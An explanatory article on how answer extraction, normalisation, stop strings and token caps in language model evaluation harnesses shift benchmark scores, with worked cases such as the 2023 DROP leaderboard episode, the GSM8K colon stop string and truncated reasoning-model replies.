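# How answer extraction and parsing choices change the results of language model evaluations

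## From a model's reply to a score

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. To find out how well a model does arithmetic or law, researchers give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 school mathematics problems with numerical answers, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Software called a harness sends the questions to the model, reads the replies and computes the score. Papers, leaderboards and product announcements then report that score as a single number, such as 87%.

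A benchmark's answer key contains a short entry such as "18" or "B", but a model's reply is usually at least a sentence and often several paragraphs of reasoning. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024), which draws on three years of maintaining the widely used Language Model Evaluation Harness, calls the difficulty of scoring such replies the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings agree are language models, the same kind of system that is being tested. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by restricting answers to a form that a simple program can check, such as one letter, one number or one exact string. The difficulty then moves to the code that finds the answer in the reply.

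### Five steps, and the replies left over

Suppose a model is given a word problem whose correct answer is 18. The harness puts the question in a prompt, which may also include a few worked examples and an instruction about how to present the answer. The model then generates tokens until it meets a stopping condition set by the harness, which may be a special end token, a particular string in the text, or a length limit. If the model reaches the length limit before stating its answer, no later step can recover that answer.

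The extractor is the rule or model that picks the answer out of a reply. If the reply finishes in time and ends "so she makes $18.00 every day," the extractor has to return "$18.00" and ignore every other number in the working. Most extractors are regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text, such as the word "Answer" followed by a colon and a capital letter. In Biderman's harness, a component named Filter extracts the answer, and users can chain any number of filters.

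The answer "$18.00" still doesn't match the key "18" as a string, so the harness first normalises both into a common form, here by dropping the dollar sign and the trailing zeros. For numbers, the code also has to handle commas, signs, units and percentages. The harness then compares the answer with the key by checking for identical strings or equal numbers, or by running a program that tests whether two formulas are equivalent. In this case both are 18, so the reply is marked correct.

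Some replies contain no clear answer to compare with the correct one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had four people read 1,000 replies to multiple-choice questions and label the answer each model intended, or choose "No valid answer" and give a reason. A reply might support one option and then name another, refuse to answer, fail to address the question, or be cut off by the token limit. It might also say "Answer: C. bank" when "bank" was option B. An annotator could label that reply invalid, but a program that takes the letter after "Answer:" would return C, so people and programs will not always agree on which replies are unreadable. When the program finds no answer, the harness must count the reply as wrong, drop it, or ask the model again.

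Evaluators can avoid parsing text by taking the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability. But many commercial interfaces do not expose those probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues point out, so outside evaluators often have to parse the model's reply.

### Accuracy as a function of two things

Molfese and colleagues write the whole procedure down in a form that is useful for everything that follows. Let f be the model, qᵢ the i-th of N questions, Cᵢ its answer options and aᵢ the key. The model produces a text tᵢ = f(qᵢ, Cᵢ). An evaluation strategy s, which here covers extraction and whatever clean-up goes with it, turns the text into an answer s(tᵢ). Then

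Acc(f, s) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[s(tᵢ) = aᵢ]

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. When s is a list of regular expressions, it returns a match if some pattern fits and an empty answer if none does. An empty answer never equals the key, so an unreadable reply stays in N and earns nothing. That is strict accuracy. Conditional accuracy divides by the readable replies only, and the parse rate, the share of replies that are readable, connects the two:

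strict accuracy = parse rate × conditional accuracy

With 100 questions, 80 readable replies and 60 correct answers, the model scores 60% on one convention and 75% on the other.

Published results seldom mention s. They take the form "model f scores 60% on this benchmark". One reason is that the extractor comes with the evaluation harness, not with the model or the dataset, and most users never choose it. Another is that papers often describe their method by citing an earlier paper's set-up. Biderman and colleagues observe that the earlier paper may have released no code, or may have described its set-up in too little detail to reproduce.

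The choice of s can also affect comparisons between models, despite a tacit assumption that it does not. If one extractor misread every model's replies equally often, the differences between models would stay roughly the same. But models phrase their answers differently, and an extractor written for one phrasing favours the models that use it. Comparisons across developers' technical reports are even less reliable, because they set Acc(f₁, s₁) against Acc(f₂, s₂) when the reports specify neither s₁ nor s₂. Even one benchmark may use more than one s. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that tasks within the same benchmark can use different extraction procedures and different denominators.

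### One reply, three answers

Consider a multiple-choice question with options A to D and the reply "The answer is B, not C." Any person reads this as B. Three ordinary rules give three results:

| Rule | Extracted answer | If the key is B | If the key is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option letter in the reply | B | correct | wrong |
| Last option letter in the reply | C | wrong | correct |
| Letter after "Answer:" | none | unreadable | unreadable |

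Each rule is reasonable for some replies. Models that reason at length tend to discuss several options before settling, so the last letter is often their conclusion. The first letter suits models that answer at once and explain afterwards. Requiring "Answer: X" makes sense if the prompt asked for it. Extraction errors can raise scores as well as lower them. In the right-hand column, for example, if the correct answer is C, the last-letter rule gives a point to a model that chose B.

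A longer list of patterns may not help. Molfese and colleagues list the 18 regular expressions they used, and none matches this reply. The closest one accepts "is B" only when it is followed by a space, a full stop or the end of the text, but in this reply it is followed by a comma.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training methods, made the last-letter mistake. It asked models to write "The answer is" and a letter on a new line, but its scorer scanned the whole response and took the last option it found. When a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer took a letter from the explanation. This lowered the scores of verbose models but not terse ones, so the errors did not cancel even though the same s was applied to every model. On one probe, the fine-tuned model showed a spurious gain of 29.8 percentage points, which the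 researchers believed, wrote up and later withdrew. The choice of extractor can also change the score of a single model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one fixed set of GSM8K replies with three extractors and got accuracies up to 35.78 points apart.

### Defensible, consequential and unreported

Psychologists met a similar problem more than a decade earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions that a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. They checked how roughly 30 articles treated reaction times that were too fast to be genuine. Some excluded everything under 100 milliseconds, others under 150, 200 or 300, and others removed the fastest 2.5%. "None of these decisions is necessarily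 incorrect", they wrote, and for that reason a researcher can justify any of them after seeing the results. In simulations on random data, a researcher who could exploit four common choices together found at least one "significant" effect 61% of the time, against a nominal 5%. They also ran a real experiment with 20 students to show that such choices can support an impossible conclusion, and reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger.

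Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this problem can arise even when researchers truthfully report that they did only one test. Let y be the data, φ the analyst's choices and T the resulting test. In a preregistered study, φ is fixed in advance, giving T(y; φ). In a fishing expedition, the analyst computes many versions and reports the best. The case between these is T(y; φ(y)), in which the analyst runs one analysis but would have run another, equally reasonable one if the data had looked different.

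People usually write extractors in this third way. They read a sample of replies, notice that the rule misses a common phrasing, and add a pattern. Molfese and colleagues tuned their 18 expressions to a sample of generated answers. This is a sensible way to write an extractor, but replies from other models would have led to a different list.

*CausalVerify* (2026), a benchmark of causal analyses by language models, discloses that its scorer changed three times after most of the outputs existed. Such disclosures are rare. The developers changed the reference value, replaced the regular expression that extracted answers with a language model, and changed how certain estimates had to match. Each change has a plausible rationale. Over the same period, the share of analyses that ran but gave a wrong result fell from 56.1% to 33.1% and then to 15.5%. The order of the models by correct answers was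 the same under the first and last scorers, so the choice between those two matters only to readers who want to know how often such analyses go wrong.

The analogy with psychology has limits. A benchmark score is normally an estimate, not a significance test, so the 61% does not carry over. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) also regards ordinary benchmarking as less exposed than behavioural experiments on models, because fixed test sets and standard metrics leave fewer choices open. That seems right for the questions and the metric, but less so for the code between them, since Vaccaro's own list of degrees of freedom in behavioural experiments includes parsing rules, the handling of refusals and retry policies. Vaccaro adds that many such choices leave "no visible trace in published work". A paper may describe its parsing rule, for example, without mentioning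 the alternatives that were tried and abandoned.

A parsing choice is hidden when it affects the results but is defensible enough that no reviewer would call it an error. Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models*, cite differences of more than 10% in many tasks between scoring by parsing script alone and scoring in which people resolved the doubtful cases. Scripts were reliable on one reading-comprehension test, RACE, but notably unreliable on another, SQuAD-V2, so it is hard to predict where they will fail.

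Laskar and colleagues found that most studies, including developers' own technical reports, do not release their parser. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a survey of 212 papers that evaluated closed models, found that 192 (about 91%) gave their prompts, but only 113 (about 53%) had a working code repository. Researchers had evidently learned that prompt wording matters, but the parser is in the code. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) applies the psychologists' term directly to the choice of scoring method, and warns that overstated results can accumulate even when no one intends to mislead.

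### Knowing the answer and following the format

Suppose the prompt had required the format "Answer: X" and the model wrote "The answer is B, not C." A strict extractor would score this reply zero, while a lenient one would accept B. Both scores can be correct because they measure different things. If the test is about geography and B is the right city, the model answered correctly and a zero is misleading. If the test is about whether other software can use the model's output, the model failed, and accepting B overstates how well it would work in practice.

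Some benchmarks explicitly serve the second purpose. IFEval, which *ReFormBench* (2026) describes as a framework of instructions that a program can verify, tests instruction-following for its own sake. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain that existing tests often fail to separate compliance from success at the task. When they isolated compliance in five models, it varied with the constraints' type, number and position in the prompt. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's format compliance once and subtract its effect from every score.

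*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports format compliance separately from the main scores, and compliance did not correspond to the quality of the answers. When the models worked through papers one at a time, 65% of the outputs from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model broke the required format, as did 42% from its 122-billion-parameter relative, while the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 complied every time. The most common fault was labelling the results "result" or "data" when the prompt had asked for "answers". The researchers repaired the broken outputs before scoring them. A strict parser would have given most of the smaller Qwen model's outputs zero, whatever they contained.

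Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, scored 72.4% on the science test ARC-Easy when the harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. It scored 26.5%, about the same as guessing, when the prompt listed lettered options and the harness compared the probabilities of the letters. The prompt changed along with the scoring, so the drop is not purely an effect of extraction. Biderman and colleagues attribute it to the model's failure to follow the lettered format. They write that if that format had been standard at the time, they might well have concluded that their training data was worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

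Asking a model for a specific format can make its answer easier to extract, but it can also change the answer. Molfese and colleagues found that models did better on science and mathematics questions when the prompt imposed no format, by 2.5 points under one model-based extractor, although their answers were harder to extract. An evaluator who tightens the format to make parsing easier may therefore be measuring slightly worse reasoning. The eight models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and the effect may well be smaller for much larger models.

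Benchmark papers should state whether they test knowledge or format compliance, but often they don't. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that only about half of the papers discussed whether their test measures what it claims to measure. If a benchmark is meant to test knowledge, the harness is at fault when it fails to extract an answer that any person could read. Verma therefore recommends checking the extractor against hand-labelled replies and using the same extractor for every model, with an exception for studies that set out to measure format compliance.

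## Stop signals, length limits and stray punctuation

An extractor can only work on the text that the harness has kept, which may be too little or too much. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, a guide to the generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library, explains that the software running the model checks after every new token for an end token, a stop string or the length limit. A stop string is ordinary text, such as "Question:", that the evaluator has chosen as a signal to stop.

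Stop strings are mainly useful for base models, which have learned to continue text but not to converse. Given a few worked examples and a new question, such a model answers and then often writes the next question in the series. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) traced one case of this to a training objective that never rewarded the model for predicting the end tokens between documents in its training data. The model therefore ran on after correct answers, and in about 60% of these cases the extra text began with the marker that opened a web page in the training data.

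The default stop string in the Language Model Evaluation Harness is whatever separates the worked examples, normally a blank line, according to *TaskConfig*, documentation from EleutherAI, the research group that maintains the harness. That works for a base model that gives short answers, but if a chat model leaves a blank line between paragraphs, its reply would be cut off after the first one. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that if a user writes the code for a line break in single quotes, the harness looks for a backslash followed by the letter n instead of a line break. EleutherAI's *Releases* mentions a bug in version 0.4.0 that sometimes cut replies off too early.

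### The DROP episode of 2023

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored every model with the same version of EleutherAI's harness. That year the leaderboard added DROP, a benchmark that gives the model a paragraph and asks a question that requires counting, sorting or arithmetic. DROP's F1 score ignores word order. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's words that are in the answer key and the share of the key's words that are in the reply.

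Three weeks later, the overwhelming majority of models had an F1 below 10 out of 100, including models that did well on the leaderboard's other tests. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post about the investigation, works through one reply. The key was 10. The model wrote "10", a blank line, and then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". It had answered correctly and started on another example. The scorer then normalised both texts:

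| Step | Start of the reply | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars | "10", two line breaks and "Passage:" stay together as one piece | 10 |
| Remove punctuation | the piece loses its colon | 10 |
| Rewrite every number as a decimal | no change, because the piece as a whole is not a number | 10.0 |
| Remove articles and surplus white space | the piece becomes two words, "10" and "passage" | 10.0 |

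The scorer then compared "10" with "10.0" and found no match. The other numbers in the reply had spaces around them, so the third step converted them normally, to 2011.0 and 1001360.0. The same failure affected any number followed by white space other than an ordinary space, whenever the key was a number. The 10 would have matched if the scorer had tidied the white space before converting the numbers.

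Even then, the reply's F1 would have been only 2 × (1/7 × 1) / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25, because the scorer counted seven words in it and only one was in the key. The other six words were there because the stop string was a full stop.

A team from Zeno, an evaluation tool, examined the replies of five models. None of the models got any decimal answers right, and good models that wrote long replies had lower scores. The harness ended each reply at the first full stop, which probably explains both findings. When a model began to write 12.25, the harness stopped it at 12. When the answer was a whole number, no full stop followed it, so the model went on to invent a new passage and was stopped only at the end of that passage's first sentence. Models that closely copied the format of the worked examples were especially prone to this, so the rule penalised them for following the prompt.

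Hugging Face repaired some of the damage without rerunning any models, by cutting each saved reply at its first line break and recomputing the scores. The new scores correlated well with the models' results on other benchmarks. But this could not restore the digits lost when a reply stopped at a decimal point. In 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the reply matched it up to the decimal point. Of the remaining replies, 40% ended in a number that might have been cut off in the same way, and faulty normalisation had spoiled others. Hugging Face estimated that more than half of the examples had to be run again. The full update had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP.

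Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard. EleutherAI's harness had followed the official DROP code very closely, so a proper fix required a new version of the benchmark's scoring. Researchers still use DROP. For example, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* reports scores of 38.56 to 46.47 for three versions of a model.

### The colon in GSM8K

GSM8K joined the leaderboard at the same time as DROP. Its stop strings were "Question:", "Question" and a colon by itself. A user gives an example of the effect in the discussion thread *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*. A model was asked for the average of three typing speeds and wrote "we add the three speeds and divide by 3:", followed by the sum and the correct answer, 52. The harness discarded everything after the colon and marked the reply wrong. An extractor that took the last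 number from the remaining text would have returned 3.

In *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, ArkaAbacus measured scores with the colon removed from the stop strings. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 85.8% to 90.9%, and Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a version fine-tuned by the company Abacus AI, rose from 67.8% to 88.9%. The gap between the two models shrank from 18 points to 2. The larger gain comes from Abacus AI's internal testing of its own model, but the leaderboard's maintainers did not dispute the problem. They replied that the overall ranking should be fair because they had frozen the harness to test every model with the same set-up, but that set-up had lowered Smaug's score by 21 points and Llama's by 5.

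The maintainers lacked the computing power to rerun more than 6,000 models, so the colon stayed until they replaced the leaderboard. They agreed in the announcement, Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, that the colon had unfairly lowered the scores of many verbose models. Some models, mostly from the developer 01.AI, had scored zero on GSM8K because of such limitations but did well on the harder mathematics test in the new version. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) mentions that the leaderboard was last updated in 2025.

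*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* found that RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, used a line break as its stop string. Qwen3.6 writes a line break in its reasoning before it reaches an answer, so the harness received empty replies and the model scored 0.0%. It scored 85.9% after the auditors removed the stop string, raised the output limit from 100 to 2,048 tokens and stripped the reasoning before extracting the answer. They made these changes together, so removing the stop string may not account for the whole gain.

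### How the token cap changes a score

A cap can end a reply at any point, including the middle of a calculation. The truncation rate is the share of replies that stop because they have reached the cap. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on all 1,319 GSM8K problems with different caps, and kept the prompts, decoding and extraction rule the same:

| Cap (new tokens) | Strict accuracy | Truncation rate |
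|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The score at 256 tokens is more likely to be mistaken for a measure of mathematical ability than the score at 8 tokens, because 51.55% is believable for a small model. Only 40.8% of the replies finished within the 256-token cap, so at least a tenth of all the questions were marked correct on the basis of a truncated reply. Because a parser can still extract an answer from a truncated reply, the parse rate cannot stand in for the truncation rate.

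A generous cap has little downside in this case. In a second sweep, Verma raised the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. The average reply grew only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because most replies ended well before either limit. Seven of the 1,319 answers changed, and the only change that affected a mark turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

No single cap suits every set-up, even for one model and one benchmark. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) also ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a 256-token cap and reasoning mode off. The model scored 87.5% in their runs and 51.55% in Verma's. Its replies averaged about 150 tokens in their runs and about 290 in Verma's, so the same cap cut off far fewer replies in their runs.

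Short token limits can also change how models rank. *CleanScore* (2026) first ran GSM8K with a limit of 320 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0%, behind OLMo-2-7B at 72.0% and Phi-3-mini at 82.0%. At 768 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B came first with 93.0%, ahead of Phi-3-mini at 87.5% and OLMo-2-7B at 86.5%. The truncation rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 29.8% to zero. Its rerun also used a parser that looked for a boxed answer, so the higher limit may not explain the whole 22-point gain.

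Some conclusions hold even under a tight length cap. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) raised a cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, and the share of replies with no extractable answer fell from 9.8% to 3.3%. Almost all the failures at the lower cap were replies that had been cut off. But the set of problems selected by difficulty hardly changed. The overlap between the sets at the two caps was 0.90, where 1 means identical, which is close to the 0.88 overlap between two runs at the same cap.

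The audit of cybersecurity benchmarks found that a length cap can also make requests fail outright. SecEval caps output at five new tokens, enough for a letter, but the service the auditors used to reach GPT-5.4 rejects any cap below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The harness searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few that happened to match the key, and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a cap of 16, the model scored 81.4%. Caps can cut off a judge model too, before it reaches its verdict.

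### Why reasoning models are especially exposed

Reasoning models write out long working, often between special markers, before they give an answer. The token cap normally covers both the working and the answer, as NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* notes in its guidance for users of its evaluation software. Its example for reasoning models sets the cap at 32,768 tokens. Verma's companion book *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual mistake, which is to copy a cap from a non-reasoning set-up, so that the model runs out of tokens before it can answer. In Verma's own test, Qwen3-8B had reasoning switched on and a cap of 256 tokens, and it used all of them on reasoning. Its answers had an average length of zero, yet it scored 8.4%, presumably because the extractor found some correct numbers in the unfinished working.

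Nie and colleagues compared the two modes at equal caps. With 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% on GSM8K without reasoning and 56.9% with it. They split the second figure into finished and truncated replies. Let F(b) be the share of replies that finish within a cap of b tokens, α_c the accuracy of those replies and α_t the accuracy of the truncated ones. Then

Acc(b) = F(b) · α_c + (1 − F(b)) · α_t

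At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the replies finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the truncated replies, 31.8% were correct, using an extractor that took the last number if it found nothing better. The formula gives an overall accuracy of 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. It is true by definition, but it shows what a higher cap can change. The newer and larger Qwen3.5-27B writes longer reasoning and finished only 0.7% of its replies at this cap. It scored 18.4% with reasoning and 95.5% without, so a reader who saw only the reasoning scores would think it much weaker than the 8-billion-parameter model.

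A length limit can make reasoning look harmful. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) switched on reasoning in Qwen3 models without changing the limit, and performance often fell on three of six datasets. The paper attributes this mostly to replies that hit the limit before reaching an answer.

Truncation is rarer with a larger cap, but it does not disappear. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested five open reasoning models on MMLU with a cap of 4,096 tokens. They counted the replies in which the reasoning never ended, and scored those replies with the extractor that worked best for each model:

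| Model | Unfinished reasoning, share of all replies | Of these: correct | Wrong | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | 37.1% | 32.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.9% | 33.8% | 22.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2% | 42.1% | 53.6% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.7% | 26.6% | 65.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 25.5% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

These shares limit how much truncation can affect the scores. If every unfinished reply had ended in a correct answer, the last model would have gained about 5 points and Qwen3-32B about 2, enough to reverse a close comparison. The extractor also determines how visible truncation is. For Qwen3-8B and the Llama model, the best extractor accepted a bare capital letter, so it nearly always found something in the unfinished reasoning, and the replies mostly counted as wrong answers. For the other three, it required a phrase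 such as "the answer is", and many more replies counted as unreadable.

Jo and colleagues say that most of these replies were unfinished because the model had begun to repeat itself, and a higher cap does not necessarily fix that. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) gave recent models 100 hard programming problems, five times each, with a cap of 128,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B reached the cap in 150 of its 500 attempts, while two GPT-5.6 models never did. A cap of 250,000 tokens raised Qwen's score only from 66.8% to 70.0%. Many of the truncated replies already contained a complete program, and the model had used the remaining tokens to recheck it. In eight attempts it used all 250,000 tokens without producing any code, and in one of those it repeated a single phrase 7,743 times.

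### When rescoring is enough

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* separates faults that an evaluator can study by rescoring stored replies from faults that require new replies. For stop signals and length caps, rescoring can shorten a stored reply or parse it differently, but it cannot supply text that the model never produced.

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| A number fails to match because a line break follows it | Correct the normalisation and rescore |
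| The model answers and then runs on | Cut the saved reply after the answer and rescore |
| A full stop cuts off a decimal | Generate again with another stop string |
| A colon or line break cuts off the working | Generate again with another stop string |
| The reply reaches the cap before the answer | Generate again with a higher cap |

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) rescored models that fill in missing code. A base model that wrote the correct line and then kept going scored zero on exact match, so the researchers cut each output to the number of lines in the reference answer. This regularly added 5 to 25 points for base models, but at most 1 point for models whose fine-tuning had taught them when to stop. A user would not have the reference answer, so the corrected score is an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve.

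One run with a high token limit can also replace separate runs at lower limits. Gao and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on its own only with a limit of 250,000 tokens, and got its score at 128,000 by treating longer replies as if they had stopped there. An evaluator who runs a model only at the lower limit can't work out its score at the higher one.

When reasoning is truncated, evaluators can try to recover an answer with less compute than a full rerun would take. Jo and colleagues gave the model its own unfinished reasoning followed by "Answer:" and had it complete the text, which recovered more correct answers than their extraction rules did. Another method is to force the answer into a fixed schema. Both methods still need new generation, and they test whether the model can answer from partial reasoning, which is not quite the original task.

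To choose among these repairs, an evaluator has to know why each reply ended. HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, has separate statistics for replies that ended at a stop string, at an end token or for an unknown reason. NVIDIA's software counts the replies with unfinished reasoning. Such figures are most useful when reported for each model separately. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the median truncation rate was low on every benchmark, but one model's rate was 85.9% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

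Dropping the truncated replies and scoring the rest tends to inflate accuracy, because harder questions tend to need longer working and the replies that finish come disproportionately from easier ones. In the test by Nie and colleagues at 512 tokens, it would have raised Qwen3-8B's score from 56.9% to 99.0%, above the 93.1% the model scored without reasoning on the full set of questions.

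## Rules that look for the answer in a full-sentence reply

When a reply is complete, the extractor still has to find the answer in it. Telling the model to write only the answer would avoid much of this work, but it lowers accuracy a lot on some tasks. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) gave 36 open models the same questions with different instructions. The models averaged 73.6% on GSM8K when they could write out their working before a last line of the form "Final answer: X", and 43.1% when they could write only that line. On MMLU the difference was under 3 points. Evaluators therefore usually let the model write at length and use a rule to pick out the answer.

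### Four kinds of pattern

In a regular expression, `[A-D]` stands for any one capital letter from A to D, and `\d` for any digit. A question mark makes the character before it optional, round brackets mark the part the program should return, and a backslash before a bracket means an actual bracket in the text. The program searches the reply for text that fits the pattern. If several pieces fit, the evaluator must choose between the first and the last.

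Most extractors look for a fixed marker, a phrase such as "answer is", the last number or the last capital letter. A perfectly clear reply can defeat each of them:

| The rule looks for | Pattern | A reply that defeats it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker | the number after `####` | "So she makes $18 a day." | no answer |
| A phrase | `answer is \(?([A-J])\)?` | "The answer is Greece." (option B) | G |
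| The last number | last match of `-?\d[\d,\.]*` | "She makes $18 a day, or $126 in 7 days." | 7 |
| The last capital letter | last match of `[^a-zA-Z0-9]([A-D])[^a-zA-Z0-9]` | "The answer is B, because the body can't make vitamin C." | C |

The `####` marker is a GSM8K convention, so the first rule works only if the model has learned to write `####` from the prompt or from its training.

*ABCD* (2026) quotes the phrase pattern from the evaluation code of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The pattern returns G for "Greece" because nothing in it requires the letter to stand alone. It also misses a bolded B, because the asterisks for bolding come between "is" and the letter. When the phrase patterns fail, the MMLU-Pro code takes the last standalone letter from A to J. That range includes I, so the code returns I for "It must be D, I think".

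The number pattern comes from *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which used it differently. Its extractor kept the last three non-empty lines of the reply and checked them for phrases such as "we cannot determine". If it found one, it recorded "No answer!", so a reply that ended "We cannot determine the price from the first sale, but the second gives 18" would count as having no answer. Otherwise, it split the lines at a phrase such as "answer is" and took the first number in the last piece. From "The answer is 3 boxes of 6, or 18" it would return 3. The pattern also matches full stops, so it captures "18." with the stop attached, and the normaliser has to remove it.

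The letter pattern from Jo and colleagues requires a character on each side of the letter, so it misses a B that ends the reply without a full stop.

Many extractors combine these rules in a cascade, which tries the most reliable rule first and moves to the next if it finds nothing. For numbers, *SLMJury* (2026) looks for the `####` marker, then a boxed value, then an answer phrase, then a whole number with commas, and finally the last number in the text. For multiple-choice questions, its last rule looks for a digit from 1 to 4 and converts it to a letter, so a reply that gives "2 reasons" for not answering could be recorded as B. A cascade finds an answer in more replies than any of its rules would alone, but if an early rule matches the wrong text, the later rules never run.

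### Missed answers and false finds

Verma used Qwen3-8B, with a cap of 512 tokens, to generate one set of replies to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, then scored the same replies with three rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave 1,192 correct answers (90.37%). Taking only a number after `####` gave 1,159 (87.87%). The third rule looked for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, and used the last number if it found none of them. It gave 720 correct answers (54.59%).

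The marker rule's errors were mostly missed answers. Some replies continued after the marker or gave their final value later, and the last-number rule recovered 33 more correct answers overall. The loose rule sometimes extracted a number too early because its patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic. For example, it could stop at "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" when the reply went on to multiply 9 by 2 and answer 18.

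The loose rule checks for a stated answer first and takes the last number only if none of its patterns match, so it differs from the last-number rule only when a pattern matches. In at least 472 replies, more than a third of the test, a pattern therefore matched and replaced a last number that was right. This check caused nearly all of the loose rule's extraction errors on these replies, even though it seems more careful than relying on position alone.

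A false find is harder to notice than a missed answer. A missed answer lowers the parse rate, which an evaluator can monitor, while a false find looks like a wrong answer from the model. The last-number rule and the loose rule both return something for any reply that contains a number, so their parse rates would be almost the same even though their scores were 36 points apart.

An extraction rule sometimes picks out text that isn't the model's answer but happens to match the correct one. This is mostly a problem on multiple-choice tests, because a stray letter has about a one in four chance of being correct when there are four options, while a stray number rarely matches the correct answer. These accidental matches make a poor rule for extracting letters look better than it is, especially with a weak model whose real answers are often wrong.

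Verma warns against concluding that taking the last number is always best. He tested one model, and its replies usually ended with the answer. A model that often added a check or a conversion after its answer would score worse under the same rule.

### Five rules for reasoning models

Jo and colleagues applied five rules to their five reasoning models on MMLU. Two came from the Language Model Evaluation Harness. One looks for an exact phrase such as "The answer is", and the other looks for a letter in round brackets near the end. Two more were their own improvements. One looks for a longer list of phrases, including "X is the answer", and the other takes the last single capital letter. For the fifth, they followed the advice of Qwen's developers and told the model to put its letter in an answer field. This changes the prompt as well as the extraction, so comparing the fifth rule with the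 others doesn't isolate the effect of the extractor.

The order of the three Qwen3 models depended on the rule. The 8-billion-parameter model came first under the exact-phrase and bracketed-letter rules, but last under the longer list of phrases. The 14-billion-parameter model came first under that list and under the last-letter rule. The 32-billion-parameter model did not come first under any of these four rules. The two DeepSeek models also changed places when Jo and colleagues switched from the bracketed letter to the last letter.

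They repeated the test on MMLU-Pro, where the scores (in %) show how unevenly a change of rule affects different models:

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| Letter in brackets | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 38.0 | 41.3 |
| Longer list of phrases | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 37.6 | 53.5 |
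| Last capital letter | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 42.2 | 45.3 |
| Harness's own MMLU-Pro rule | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 | 43.3 | 58.3 |

The results in the first row are implausible, but those in the third and fourth are both plausible. Switching from the list of phrases to the last letter lowers the Qwen-based DeepSeek model's score by 8.2 points and raises the Llama-based one's by 4.6, which shrinks the gap between them from 15.9 points to 3.1.

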